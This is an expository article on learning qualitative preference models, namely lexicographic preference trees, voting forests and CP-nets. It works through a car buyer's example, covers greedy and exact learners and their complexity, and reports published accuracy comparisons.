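# Learning qualitative preference models from pairwise choices and observed behaviour

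## What a qualitative preference model is and the two kinds of data it learns from

A qualitative preference model is a compact record of which options a person prefers to which others. It ranks cars, flights or dinners without giving any of them a score. Such models are useful in programs that help people choose, like an online configurator that has to guess which of thousands of possible cars to show first, a shop's recommendation page, or a viewer that picks which parts of a medical file to display. People rarely write out their preferences for a program, so it has to learn them from answers to questions like "which of these two would you rather have?", from behaviour such as clicks and purchases, or from a mixture of the two.

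### Options, orders and numbers

An attribute is a feature that describes options and has a finite set of values. An option is one complete combination of values. Take a person who is choosing a car and cares about three attributes: price (low or high), fuel (electric or petrol) and gearbox (automatic or manual). That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options. The person prefers a low price to a high one and electric fuel to petrol. The gearbox they want depends on the fuel: automatic in an electric car, manual in a petrol car. (Hardly anyone sells an electric car with a manual gearbox, but a model over these attributes has to place it somewhere all the same.)

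A preference order is a relation between options, written ⪰ and read "at least as good as". It must be transitive, so if A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C, then A ⪰ C. Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, derive from it four possible relations between two different options. A is strictly better than B, written A ≻ B, when A ⪰ B holds and B ⪰ A does not. B is strictly better than A when B ⪰ A holds and A ⪰ B does not. The person is indifferent between the options when both hold, and the options are incomparable when neither does.

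Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse, since in both cases the model ranks neither option above the other. If a buyer is indifferent between a red car and a blue one, a program may show either. If the two cars are incomparable, the program lacks information, and one more question might settle the matter. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, first published in 2004, define incomparability using complete rankings. Two options A and B are incomparable when one ranking that fits everything in the model puts A above B and another puts B above A. Incomparability in this sense is a gap in the model, and the person may still have a firm view. Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, in *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*, assume that the person can always choose when asked, so that a complete ranking without ties lies behind the answers, largely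 to keep the notation simple.

Numerical models do the same job with a utility function, which assigns a number to every option. For the car buyer, one could give 4 points for a low price, 2 for electric fuel and 1 for a gearbox that suits the fuel. The best car then scores 7, the worst scores 0, and all eight cars get different scores. Raising the 4 to 400 changes the scores but not the ranking, so nobody could tell the two functions apart from the buyer's ranking alone. A qualitative model keeps only the ranking. It therefore omits strength of preference and can't be used to judge gambles, such as an even chance of the best or the worst car against a middling car for certain. Boutilier and colleagues leave risk out of their account. A qualitative model also needs less information from people, and they argue that typical users may have neither the patience nor the ability to supply much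 more than rankings of fairly narrow sets of outcomes.

The buyer could write down a full ranking of eight cars. With 16 attributes of two values each, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 options and 65,536 × 65,535 / 2 ≈ 2.1 billion pairs. Many answers can be inferred by transitivity, but even an ideal sorting method would need the buyer to compare about 950,000 pairs in the worst case, which would take 110 days nonstop at ten seconds each. Sixteen is also a modest number of attributes. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, point to recommender systems that describe products with thousands of variables, only a small fraction of which affect anyone's preferences.

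Structure in the buyer's preferences lets one answer cover many pairs. If the buyer's preference for electric fuel does not depend on anything else, a single answer about fuel covers every pair of cars that differ only in fuel. That is four pairs among the eight cars, and 32,768 pairs in a domain with 16 binary attributes. Lexicographic preference trees and conditional preference networks both use this kind of structure, but they differ in how many pairs one answer covers. Liu and Truszczynski (2016), in *Learning Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees and Forests*, note that eliciting even these compact models directly from users is often impractical, which is why the field studies how to learn them.

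### The car buyer's preferences as a tree

A lexicographic preference tree, or LP-tree, compares two options on the most important attribute where they differ, just as a dictionary orders two words by the first letter where they differ. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) defines price as more important than fuel if the person would rather have the better price than the better fuel.

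Suppose that for the car buyer price comes first, then fuel, then gearbox. The LP-tree is then a single column of three nodes:

1. Price: low ≻ high
2. Fuel: electric ≻ petrol
3. Gearbox: in an electric car automatic ≻ manual; in a petrol car manual ≻ automatic

To compare two cars, start at the top and go down until you reach an attribute on which they differ. That node decides the pair, and nothing further down counts. A cheap petrol automatic and an expensive electric automatic already differ at the top, so the cheap one wins. A cheap petrol automatic and a cheap petrol manual agree on price and fuel and part at the gearbox, where the rule for petrol cars puts the manual first. Doing this for all pairs gives one complete ranking:

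1. cheap electric automatic
2. cheap electric manual
3. cheap petrol manual
4. cheap petrol automatic
5. expensive electric automatic
6. expensive electric manual
7. expensive petrol manual
8. expensive petrol automatic

The break between ranks 4 and 5 shows a drawback of the method. The worst cheap car, at rank 4, is preferred to the best expensive car, at rank 5, because no improvement in fuel or gearbox can make up for the higher price.

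In Booth and colleagues' general definition of the tree, every node has one attribute and a table of preferred values, and every attribute appears exactly once on each branch from the root to a leaf. They show that such a tree always yields a complete ranking. It orders every pair of different options because every attribute appears on each branch, so the two options must have different values at some node. The preferences also never form a cycle, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The node that decides between A and B and the node that decides between B and C both lie on the branch that B follows. If they are different nodes, either A or C has the same value as B at the higher one, so A and C first differ there, and A has the better value. If they are the same node, the order of values at that node puts A above C.

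A preference in the tree may depend only on attributes higher up, because otherwise the tree can't rank some pairs. Suppose gearbox is above fuel, but the gearbox preference still depends on fuel, and we compare an electric automatic with a petrol manual at the same price. Each car has the preferred gearbox for its own fuel. They differ at the gearbox node, but neither half of the preference table applies to both cars, so the tree can't rank them.

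In these trees, both the preferred values and the order of importance can be conditional or unconditional. The car buyer's tree has one conditional preference, since the preferred gearbox depends on the fuel, and an unconditional order of importance. When the order of importance is conditional, the tree branches. In Booth and colleagues' example, a computer buyer prefers any laptop to any desktop. For a laptop, colour matters next, because she does not want to turn up to a meeting with the usual black one, and she prefers yellow. For a desktop, the disc drive matters next and colour comes last, with black preferred to yellow. She therefore prefers a yellow desktop with a DVD writer to a black desktop with a read-only drive, despite its colour.

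Branching can make a tree much larger. A tree over 16 binary attributes has 16 nodes if the order of importance is unconditional. If the order can vary on every branch, the tree can have 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 nodes, about as many as there are options in the list it was meant to replace. A tree without branches can also become large if the table at each node depends on all the attributes above it.

Many systems also shorten trees by leaving out attributes that seem not to matter. Without the gearbox node in the car buyer's tree, a cheap petrol automatic and a cheap petrol manual reach the same leaf. Allen, Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models*, count two such options as equivalent, whereas Fargier and Mengin count them as incomparable. The tree is compatible with both readings, so comparing results between papers requires knowing which one each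 paper uses.

### Forests that vote

A program can keep several trees instead of one and combine their rankings by voting. Allen and colleagues call the result an LP-forest and mention the Borda and Copeland rules as options.

Simple majority voting on each pair can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three trees all rank a low price, electric fuel and an automatic gearbox as better, with no conditions, and differ only in the order of importance. The first tree's order is price, fuel, gearbox; the second's is fuel, gearbox, price; and the third's is gearbox, price, fuel. Consider three cars that each have exactly one good value: a cheap petrol manual, an expensive electric manual and an expensive petrol automatic. Two of the three trees rank the cheap car above the electric one, two rank the electric car above the automatic one, and two rank the automatic car above the cheap one, so the majority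 preferences form a cycle.

Borda's rule avoids the circle. It gives an option one point for every option that a tree places below it, and adds up the points over the trees. Each of the three cars gets 7 points, so they tie, and a car with two good values gets 14. The forest therefore ranks cars by their number of good values, which none of its trees does alone. This shows that a forest can represent compromises between attributes that a strict order of importance rules out. Computing the points doesn't require listing all the options, since Fargier and Mengin show that counting the options above a given one is tractable for an LP-tree, and the points follow from that count.

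In experiments, *Preference learning and optimization for partial lexicographic preference forests over combinatorial domains* (2018) found that forests of small trees learned from examples predicted better than single trees, and that the choice of voting rule had no major effect on the combined order. However, a vote among dozens of trees is harder to understand and correct than a single three-line tree, which a buyer can read and say "no, fuel matters more to me than price".

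### The car buyer's preferences as a CP-net

The philosopher Hansson told his wife, while they were choosing a table, that a round one would be better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of about the same height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table is better than any square one. Boutilier and colleagues quote the story because they think most stated preferences carry an unspoken "all else being equal", and they built a model on that reading.

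A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a graph with one node for each attribute. An arrow from fuel to gearbox means that the fuel affects which gearbox the person prefers; fuel is then a parent of gearbox. Each node has a table that orders the attribute's values for every combination of its parents' values. The car buyer's CP-net has one arrow and four rules:

- low price ≻ high price
- electric ≻ petrol
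- if electric: automatic ≻ manual
- if petrol: manual ≻ automatic

Koriche and Zanuttini measure the size of a CP-net as the number of rules plus the number of arrows, which is 5 here. The CP-net has the same rules as the tree but leaves out the order of importance. Price and fuel have no arrow between them, and no rule ranks one above the other.

Each rule compares only two options that differ in exactly one attribute. A pair like this is called a swap, and the four rules order all 12 swaps among the eight cars. To compare cars that differ in more than one attribute, we look for an improving sequence, which is a chain of options from the worse car to the better one in which each step improves one attribute according to some rule.

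An expensive petrol automatic can be turned into a cheap electric manual through a series of improvements. Changing the gearbox first is an improvement because manual is better in a petrol car. Switching the fuel to electric and then lowering the price are also improvements, so the cheap electric manual is the better car. The order of the steps matters. If a search changed the fuel first, it would reach an electric automatic, and switching that to manual would make it worse. No rule allows a change back to petrol, so the search could not reach the cheap electric manual, even though an improving sequence exists.

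The CP-net leaves the expensive electric automatic and the cheap petrol automatic incomparable, whereas the tree put the cheap one ahead. They are incomparable because no improving sequence leads from either car to the other. Going from the expensive car to the cheap one lowers the price, which is an improvement, but it also changes the fuel from electric to petrol, which is a change for the worse. The reverse improves the fuel but raises the price.

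This is the correct answer given what the CP-net contains. For CP-nets without loops, Boutilier and colleagues prove that an improving sequence from B to A exists exactly when A is above B in every complete ranking that obeys all the rules. The eight cars form 28 pairs. The rules order 12 of them directly and sequences of two or more steps order another 10, which leaves 6 incomparable. Fourteen complete rankings obey the rules, and five of these come from LP-trees with one attribute at each node, including the tree that puts price first. That tree therefore never contradicts the CP-net about these cars. It also orders the six incomparable pairs, using an order of importance that the CP-net does not record.

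A CP-net contains a little information about importance that nobody has to state. An electric manual has the right fuel but the wrong gearbox for that fuel, while a petrol manual at the same price has the wrong fuel but the right gearbox for it. The two cars differ only in fuel, so the electric one is preferred. Getting the parent (fuel) right therefore matters more than getting the child (gearbox) right, which Boutilier and colleagues find somewhat surprising. But this information doesn't settle every comparison. In one of their examples, a diner prefers meat to fish as a main course, and chooses the soup to suit the main course and the wine to suit the soup. The rules don't determine whether a fish dinner with the right soup and wine is better than a meat dinner in which both are wrong.

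Indifference between two values can make the rules contradictory. Suppose the car buyer says electric and petrol are equally good but keeps the two gearbox rules, preferring an automatic if the car is electric and a manual if it is petrol. At a given price, an electric automatic is then better than an electric manual, which is as good as a petrol manual. The petrol manual is better than a petrol automatic, which is as good as the electric automatic. This makes the electric automatic better than itself, so no ranking fits the rules. Boutilier and colleagues therefore allow indifference between two values of an attribute only where the tables for the attribute's children are the same for both values.

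This buyer probably meant that the fuel and the gearbox should match, which raises the other difficulty. The fuel affects the preferred gearbox and the gearbox affects the preferred fuel, so the arrows form a loop. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014, first published in 2008) gives the example of a diner who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish. That CP-net is consistent, and no CP-net without a loop gives the same order. Other loops are contradictory, and it can be very hard to find out which kind one has. Boutilier and colleagues consider only CP-nets without loops, partly because they found it difficult to think of sensible examples with loops, and they suggest merging the attributes in a loop into one. That seems a fair solution for wine and food, where the merged attribute has only four values, but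 merging a loop of ten binary attributes would produce an attribute with 1,024 values.

### What each model can express, and what it costs to use

In the CP-net, the statement "low price is better than high price" applies only when all else is equal, so it orders 4 pairs of cars. At the root of the LP-tree, the same statement applies whatever the other attributes are, so it orders all 16 pairs of a cheap car and an expensive one. Fargier and Mengin write both models in a common language of conditional statements with an optional "irrespective of" clause. An LP-tree attaches this clause to every node that has other attributes below it, while a CP-net never includes it.

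That is why a CP-net cannot express a simple trade-off. Suppose cars differ only in price and fuel, and a person prefers a low price to a high one and electric to petrol, but would choose a cheap petrol car over an expensive electric one. CP-net rules change one attribute at a time, so any path between those two cars must pass through the cheap electric car, which is better than both, or the expensive petrol car, which is worse than both. Neither can be an intermediate step on a path where each car is better than the last. Fargier and Mengin use an example of this form to show that models without the clause express strictly less than models with it.

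LP-trees also cannot represent some rankings. If the utility function gives a low price 2.5 points instead of 4, and gives electric fuel 2 and a suitable gearbox 1, then a cheap petrol manual scores 3.5, an expensive electric automatic 3 and a cheap petrol automatic 2.5. This buyer prefers a cheap petrol car to the expensive electric automatic only if the petrol car is a manual. The ranking obeys all four rules of the CP-net, but no LP-tree with one attribute at each node can produce it. Price cannot be at the root, because the expensive electric automatic beats the cheap petrol automatic. Fuel cannot be at the root, because the cheap petrol manual beats the expensive electric automatic. Gearbox cannot be at the root either, because the preferred gearbox depends on the fuel. Fargier and Mengin remove this limit by allowing several attributes at one node, with a table that orders their combinations.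 With enough attributes in a node, a tree can represent any order. In the extreme case, one node holds all the attributes and its table is the full ranking, which is too long to write down when there are many attributes.

So the tree's ability to order every pair is useful only when its order of importance is right. If the 2.5-point buyer's answers led a program to put price first, the program would wrongly rank a cheap petrol automatic above the expensive electric automatic. The CP-net would have left that pair incomparable. A shop that must display something in first place may prefer a guess. Incomparable pairs are more useful to a program that otherwise acts on someone's behalf without asking, because they show where it should ask.

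CP-nets stay small as long as each attribute has few parents. With 16 binary attributes and at most two parents each, the tables hold fewer than 64 rules in total. But an attribute that depends on all 15 others needs a table of 2¹⁵ = 32,768 rules, even if the preference can be stated in one sentence. In an example from Fargier and Mengin, a person wants an extra feature only if everything else about the product is as they like it. In a language that allows general conditions, the number of statements needed grows linearly with the number of attributes, while the CP-net's table doubles with each added attribute.

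The two models differ most in what it takes to compare a pair. In an LP-tree a program walks down from the root until it finds the deciding node. In a CP-net it has to find an improving sequence or establish that there is none. Boutilier and colleagues treat this as a planning problem, like finding a series of moves from a starting position to a goal, in which the legal moves are the improvements that the rules allow. The dead end in the car example is the kind of thing that makes planning hard. Attributes lower down in a larger CP-net may also have to change back and forth as their parents change, and in the worst case the improving sequences can be exponentially long. The cost depends on the shape of the graph:

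| Model and pair | Cost of the comparison | Shown by |
|---|---|---|
| LP-tree, any pair | polynomial | Fargier and Mengin |
| CP-net without loops, swap | linear in the number of attributes | Koriche and Zanuttini |
| CP-net that forms a tree, binary attributes | quadratic in the number of attributes | Boutilier and colleagues |
| CP-net with at most one directed path between any two attributes, binary attributes | NP-complete | Boutilier and colleagues |
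| CP-net, loops allowed | PSPACE-complete | Goldsmith and colleagues |

NP-complete problems are the hardest in a large class called NP, and no one has a method that solves them quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are even harder. The comparison problem is therefore NP-hard (at least as hard as anything in NP) for CP-nets in general, even those without loops. Fargier and Mengin add that showing two options are incomparable is also NP-hard. Swaps are the exception because the two options agree on the parents of the attribute that differs, so the program can find the answer in one row of one table. This is one reason methods for learning CP-nets rely so heavily on swaps.

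The hardness affects fewer applications than one might expect from the table. To find the best option in a CP-net without loops, a program sets each attribute in turn, parents before children, to its best value given its parents. For the car buyer, this gives the cheap electric automatic, or the cheap petrol manual if the dealer has only petrol cars. To list products in an order that contradicts none of the rules, a program does not have to establish that each product beats the next one, only that the next one does not beat it. Boutilier and colleagues show how to build such a list for m options and n attributes in time proportional to nm². Deciding whether A definitely beats B is the hard problem, and unfortunately a program has to solve it to check a CP-net against a record of somebody's choices.

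### Explicit and implicit data

Those records contain either explicit or implicit data. Explicit data are preferences that a person states on request, such as ratings or answers to comparison queries, which show two options and ask which one the person prefers. If the car buyer sees the cheap petrol automatic next to the expensive electric automatic and picks the cheap one, the program has one comparison, between the two cars that the CP-net could not order. Implicit data are behaviour from which a program infers a preference, although the person did not act in order to state one. Allen and colleagues mention the time a user spends on each option and how their clicks are distributed among the options. A dealer's sales history is another example. If most past customers bought electric cars, a program may infer that they prefer electric fuel, though no customer ever answered a question about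 it. Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) learn LP-trees from such histories in *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*. They assume that a product somebody bought probably ranks high among that person's preferences, but not necessarily first, because the buyer may have lost track of all the possible combinations, followed an advertisement, or found that the car they really wanted was out of stock.

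## Fitting a model to a set of comparisons

The goal is to find the model that best reproduces a set of comparisons, each recording that a person preferred one option to another. The usual method for LP-trees is greedy. It picks the best attribute for the root, then the best attribute for what remains, and never revises a choice. In what follows, every comparison counts equally, although a program can give less weight to answers that seem less reliable.

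### The greedy learner on eight comparisons

Three letters describe each car's price (l or h), fuel (e or p) and gearbox (a or m), so lpm is a low-priced petrol manual. The car buyer has made eight comparisons. The last three columns show the preferred car's value on each attribute where the two cars differ, and a dash where they agree.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Price | Fuel | Gearbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
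| 1 | lpm | hem | low | petrol | – |
| 2 | lea | hea | low | – | – |
| 3 | lpa | hea | low | petrol | – |
| 4 | lea | lpa | – | electric | – |
| 5 | hem | hpa | – | electric | manual |
| 6 | lem | hpm | low | electric | – |
| 7 | hea | hem | – | – | automatic |
| 8 | lpm | lpa | – | – | manual |

The learner counts how many comparisons each attribute would decide correctly and how many wrongly if that attribute were at the root. It tries both orders of the attribute's values and keeps the better one. Fuel decides five comparisons, and preferring electric gets three right and two wrong. Gearbox decides three, and preferring manual gets two right and one wrong. Price decides four, and preferring a low price gets all four right, so price becomes the root.

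The learner then removes comparisons 1, 2, 3 and 6, because price has decided them and nothing lower in the tree can change the result. Of the other four, fuel decides two, both correctly, while gearbox would decide three and get one wrong, so fuel goes second. That leaves comparisons 7 and 8, in which the buyer chose the automatic once and the manual once. A gearbox node with one fixed order gets one of them wrong, so the unconditional tree scores 7 of 8. No other tree with fixed orders can do better, because the cars in each of these two pairs differ only in gearbox, and any tree has to use gearbox to decide between them.

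If the preferred gearbox may depend on fuel, the node can put automatic first for electric cars and manual first for petrol cars. The tree then fits all eight comparisons, and it is the same tree that described this buyer's preferences earlier. A tree in which the preferred gearbox depends on price instead fits equally well, because comparison 7 is about expensive cars and comparison 8 is about cheap ones. The two trees disagree about cheap electric cars and expensive petrol cars, and the buyer has not yet compared gearboxes for either. Asking for one such comparison would distinguish between the two trees.

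If the order of importance may vary between branches, then after placing a node the learner divides the undecided comparisons by the value that both options share and continues separately in each branch. Here, comparisons 4 and 8 would go to the cheap branch, and 5 and 7 to the expensive branch. The learner would then have only two comparisons from which to find each branch's order of importance.

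### What counts as the best attribute

Published learners score attributes differently, and the car data show that this matters. Liu and Truszczynski choose the attribute that decides the most comparisons correctly. At the second step, fuel and gearbox tie with two each. If the learner chooses gearbox, it gets one comparison wrong that it cannot recover later, because the gearbox table can depend only on attributes above it, which then exclude fuel. The final tree decides 7 of the 8 comparisons correctly, even with conditional preferences.

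Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, choose the attribute with the fewest errors, which here is fuel. This rule can also go wrong, because an attribute that decides nothing makes no errors. They give an example with six attributes, six comparisons and preferred values fixed in advance. The greedy learner starts with a useless attribute and gets all six comparisons wrong, while the best order gets two wrong.

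*Learning Conditional Lexicographic Preference Trees* (Bräuning and Hüllermeier, 2016) scores each attribute by the ratio (right − wrong) / (right + wrong) and breaks ties in favour of the attribute that decides more comparisons. Fuel again scores highest, with 1 against 1/3 for gearbox. On a larger dataset, though, an attribute that decides only one comparison, and decides it correctly, would score higher than one that gets 999 right and one wrong.

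Removing decided comparisons before scoring the remaining attributes again also matters. Take-the-best, a decision rule that psychologists proposed as a model of quick human judgment, ranks attributes only once, by the share of their decisions that are correct. On the car data, these shares are 1 for price, 2/3 for gearbox and 3/5 for fuel, so gearbox comes second. But fuel's two errors are on comparisons 1 and 3, which price has already decided correctly, so it makes none on the comparisons that remain. Schmitt and Martignon give a set of four comparisons on which take-the-best makes an error and their greedy learner makes none.

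### A perfect fit and the fewest errors

Finding a tree that fits every comparison is usually much easier than finding the tree with the fewest errors. Suppose some unconditional tree fits every comparison, and the learner finds an attribute that makes no errors on the comparisons still undecided. Placing that attribute next is safe, because it only shortens the list of undecided comparisons, and the other attributes can follow in the order they had in the perfect tree. The learner therefore never has to undo a choice, and Schmitt and Martignon prove that choosing the attribute with the fewest errors at each step always finds a perfect order if there is one.

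Booth and colleagues extend this argument to conditional trees over binary attributes. For each type of tree, the table shows how hard it is to decide whether a tree of that type fits all the comparisons.

| Preferred values | Same order of importance everywhere | Order of importance may vary by branch |
|---|---|---|
| known in advance | polynomial | polynomial |
| learned, the same in every branch | polynomial | NP-complete |
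| learned, may be conditional | polynomial | polynomial |

The NP-complete case is odd because both a simpler and a more flexible type of tree are easy to fit. Their explanation gives the computer buyer different preferences. Suppose she prefers a yellow laptop with a DVD writer to a black one with a read-only drive. The learner may rank yellow above black and put colour next in the laptop branch. Among desktops, however, she chooses black over yellow whichever of the two has the writer. A tree still fits if black is better everywhere and the drive matters more than colour for laptops, but the learner has already ranked yellow above black in the laptop branch and gets stuck. Conditional preferences would avoid this by allowing each branch its own favourite colour. A single order of importance would also avoid it, because there would be no separate branches to conflict.

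Real data rarely allow a perfect fit. Booth and colleagues call their learner error-sensitive because it reports failure when no attribute is free of errors. The natural alternative, finding the tree with the fewest errors, is NP-complete for all six types in the table.

Schmitt and Martignon prove that minimising errors is hard by translating a standard hard problem into it. That problem is to choose as few people as possible so that each of several committees has at least one member among them. The translation uses one attribute for each person and one extra attribute. For each person, there is a comparison that the extra attribute decides correctly and the person's attribute decides wrongly. For each committee, there is a comparison that the extra attribute decides wrongly and every member's attribute decides correctly. To get a committee's comparison right, the tree has to place at least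 one member's attribute above the extra attribute, and each attribute placed there causes one error. The minimum number of errors therefore equals the minimum number of people.

No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the committee problem to within a constant factor unless P = NP, and by this construction the same is true of minimizing a lexicographic order's errors. The greedy learner has a weaker guarantee: with n attributes whose preferred values are known, it makes at most n times the minimum number of errors. If the best order of ten attributes makes three errors, the greedy one makes at most 30. When the learner may also choose the preferred values, it can easily get half the comparisons right with any order of importance, because for each attribute one of the two directions is right at least half the time, but this is no better than guessing. If the best tree makes one error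 in 1,000 comparisons, a tree that makes 500 still satisfies the guarantee.

### Why CP-nets are harder to fit

A CP-net can leave two options incomparable, so it can fit a comparison in either of two senses. In the strict sense, the CP-net must entail the comparison, which means that an improving sequence leads from the rejected option to the preferred one. In the weak sense, it only has to not entail the opposite comparison.

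The car buyer's CP-net contradicts none of the eight comparisons but entails only six. It leaves open comparisons 1 and 3, in which the buyer chose a cheap petrol car over an expensive electric one. No consistent CP-net could entail all eight. To entail comparison 3, it would need an improving sequence from hea to lpa. The first step cannot lead to hem or hpa, because comparisons 5 and 7 put both below hea. It could lead to lea, but comparison 4 puts lea above lpa, so no improving sequence can continue from there to lpa. A learner that requires strict fit will therefore fail on this buyer's data, even though the buyer's lexicographic preferences are consistent.

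Fitting comparisons in the weak sense is hard even for CP-nets with no arrows. If the attributes are binary, the learner has to find one preferred value for each. Comparison 1 then requires that low price be better than high or that petrol be better than electric. Every comparison becomes an either-or condition like this, and satisfying all of them at once is the satisfiability problem, the textbook example of an NP-complete problem. Booth and colleagues credit Lang and Mengin with the NP-completeness result, and derive the odd case in their table from it.

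In *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees*, Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009) prove that learning CP-nets from pairwise comparisons is intractable even under several simplifying assumptions. But if the comparisons meet certain conditions, their algorithm finds a CP-net that entails all of them. The algorithm is also "probably approximately correct" under these conditions, which means that with enough data it very likely returns a net that predicts most new comparisons correctly. This guarantee may not apply to a program that records whatever pairs come up, because its data may not meet the conditions.

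Restricting the comparisons to swaps helps because only one attribute could explain each choice, so each swap fills in a single row of one table. The car data contain four swaps, comparisons 2, 4, 7 and 8. Comparison 2 gives the rule for price and comparison 4 gives the rule for fuel. Comparisons 7 and 8 conflict unless gearbox has a parent, which could be either fuel or price. With 16 attributes and at most two parents each, a learner has only 121 possible parent sets to check for each attribute. It can avoid loops by adding attributes one at a time and choosing each one's parents only from the attributes already in the net.

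Another solution is to restrict the shape of the net. Allen, Siler and Goldsmith consider binary CP-nets that form a tree, for which strict learning was already known to take polynomial time. They introduce a compact encoding that allows local search, in which a program changes a candidate net a little at a time. Unlike an exact learner, their algorithm can handle noisy comparisons. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* also allows for incoherent answers, but its learner selects its own queries.

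### How accurately trees predict comparisons

In 2016, Liu and Truszczynski ran the most detailed test of LP-trees on large sets of comparisons. They built the comparisons from 12 public classification datasets, in which every item has a label, and limited every dataset to ten attributes with at most four values each. They counted two items as a comparison whenever one had a better label than the other. A dataset of 1,728 cars with four labels, from unacceptable to very good, gave 682,721 comparisons.

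They fitted trees to 70% of the comparisons and tested them on the remaining 30%. The table gives held-out accuracy for six of the datasets. In the fully conditional trees, both the preferred values and the order of importance may vary. Each forest has 5,000 unconditional trees, each trained on 50 randomly drawn comparisons, and decides each pair by majority vote.

| Dataset | Unconditional tree, greedy | Fully conditional tree, greedy | Forest, greedy | Forest, exact |
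|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 95.5% | 97.8% | 95.8% | 96.9% |
| Nursery | 92.9% | 93.0% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Ionosphere | 87.1% | 90.4% | 83.0% | 92.5% |
| Car Evaluation | 85.8% | 86.0% | 91.9% | 89.2% |
| German Credit | 74.3% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Mushroom | 71.6% | 76.6% | 78.8% | 90.2% |

Even the unconditional trees exceeded 85% accuracy on eight of the 12 datasets. Conditional trees were about two percentage points more accurate on average, but they can be far larger. On the credit data, the average tree grew from about 10 nodes to 190, while accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. Someone who wants to read and correct the model would probably do better with the small tree.

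The learner also needed few comparisons. On the car data, an unconditional tree learned from 250 comparisons reached 83.6% accuracy, and one learned from 477,904 reached 85.8%. If the same were true of people's choices, a few hundred answers would bring this kind of tree close to its best accuracy.

Comparisons built from classification datasets come from class labels rather than human choices. A benign tumour is "preferred" to a malignant one, and an edible mushroom to a poisonous one. The labels for the wines and vehicle silhouettes have no natural order, so Liu and Truszczynski chose one arbitrarily. Because all the comparisons in a dataset follow a single ranking of labels, they never form a cycle, whereas people's choices sometimes do. Two items with the same label also never appear as a test pair, although shoppers often hesitate between two cars that are about equally good. Liu and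 Truszczynski list experiments with human subjects as future work.

Liu and Truszczynski's scores probably also benefit from their random split of the pairs, because a car in a test pair will usually have appeared in many training pairs. Bräuning and Hüllermeier, who also used classification data, held out the items themselves, so their trees had to rank items they had not been fitted to. They report a C-index, the share of pairs with different labels that are ranked correctly, with a tie counted as half. Their conditional trees reached 0.67 on the SPECT Heart dataset, against 95.7% for Liu and Truszczynski's, and 0.63 against 75.7% on German Credit. The split can't be the whole explanation, because the studies prepared the data differently and Bräuning and Hüllermeier's trees scored higher on the mushroom data (1.00 against 76.6%).

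Bräuning and Hüllermeier conclude that conditional trees are worth the added complexity, largely because theirs did much better on some datasets than LexRank, an older learner of unconditional orders. On the Ionosphere radar data, their trees scored 0.92 and LexRank scored 0.57. But Liu and Truszczynski's unconditional trees got 87.1% on a version of the same dataset, which suggests that much of the gap is due to how LexRank orders the attributes rather than to the unconditional model itself.

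Other kinds of model often predict slightly better. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, had the best score on seven of the ten two-label datasets in Bräuning and Hüllermeier's comparison. Liu and Truszczynski found that decision trees trained to classify pairs as better or worse generally beat LP-trees, though rarely by more than three points. However, a classifier of pairs gives no order of importance that a person could check, and it can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

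### Greedy, exact and genetic learners

The greedy learner can miss the best tree. Liu and Truszczynski compared it with an exact learner that uses answer-set programming, a method in which logical rules describe a valid solution and a general solver searches for the best one. With 250 training comparisons, the greedy unconditional tree came within two percentage points of the exact one on 10 of the 12 datasets. The exceptions were Ionosphere (79.6% for the greedy tree, 87.0% for the exact one) and Mushroom (70.3% and 84.8%). The greedy learner's running time grew in proportion to the number of comparisons, while the exact learner's grew exponentially and could exceed a 120-second limit with as few as 250 comparisons.

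Forests make exact learning feasible again, because each tree is trained on only 50 comparisons. Forests of exact trees beat forests of greedy trees on 10 of the 12 datasets, and on the mushroom dataset they raised accuracy from 78.8% to 90.2%. They are well suited to a program that only has to predict choices, not explain them to the buyer.

Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, fit lexicographic lists, which are LP-trees without branches, and find the best one by dynamic programming. This works because the comparisons left undecided by the first few attributes are the same whatever order those attributes are in. A program can therefore find the best order for each set of attributes from the best orders for smaller sets. With ten attributes, it considers 1,024 sets instead of 3,628,800 orders. The number of sets still doubles with each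 added attribute, so exact search is limited to fairly small problems.

For larger problems, a genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate lists and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. Its lists came very close to the optimal ones and predicted new comparisons more accurately than the greedy learner's. Greedy learning is still a sensible first choice because it is fast and simple, but there is little reason to accept its errors for an unbranched list of about ten attributes, where an exact answer is feasible.

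### Overfitting and pruning

The tree with the fewest errors on the training data may still predict badly. Suppose the car buyer makes two more comparisons. In the ninth, hpm over hpa, the buyer chooses a manual in an expensive petrol car, which fits the rule that the gearbox depends on fuel. In the tenth, the buyer picks lem over lea by mistake. If the gearbox table depends on both price and fuel, it has four rows, and each row matches the one comparison that applies to it. A tree with this table fits all 10 comparisons, while the correct tree fits only 9, but it will keep recommending manuals in cheap electric cars.

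A tree that always puts manual first also scores 9 of 10, but it treats comparison 7, which was sincere, as the mistake. Preferring the smaller tree therefore doesn't solve the problem here. Only more answers about gearboxes can distinguish the two trees.

This risk is greater for flexible trees than for simple ones. Schmitt and Martignon prove that, for n binary attributes, the largest set of pairs on which unconditional trees can match every possible combination of answers has n pairs. Booth and colleagues show that for trees with conditional preferences, the largest such set has 2ⁿ − 1 pairs. With 16 attributes, these limits are 16 and 65,535 pairs, so a perfect fit to a few hundred comparisons is weak evidence that a conditional tree is right. Booth and colleagues don't consider learning conditional trees hopeless, because decision trees are about as flexible and people have used them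 with great success.

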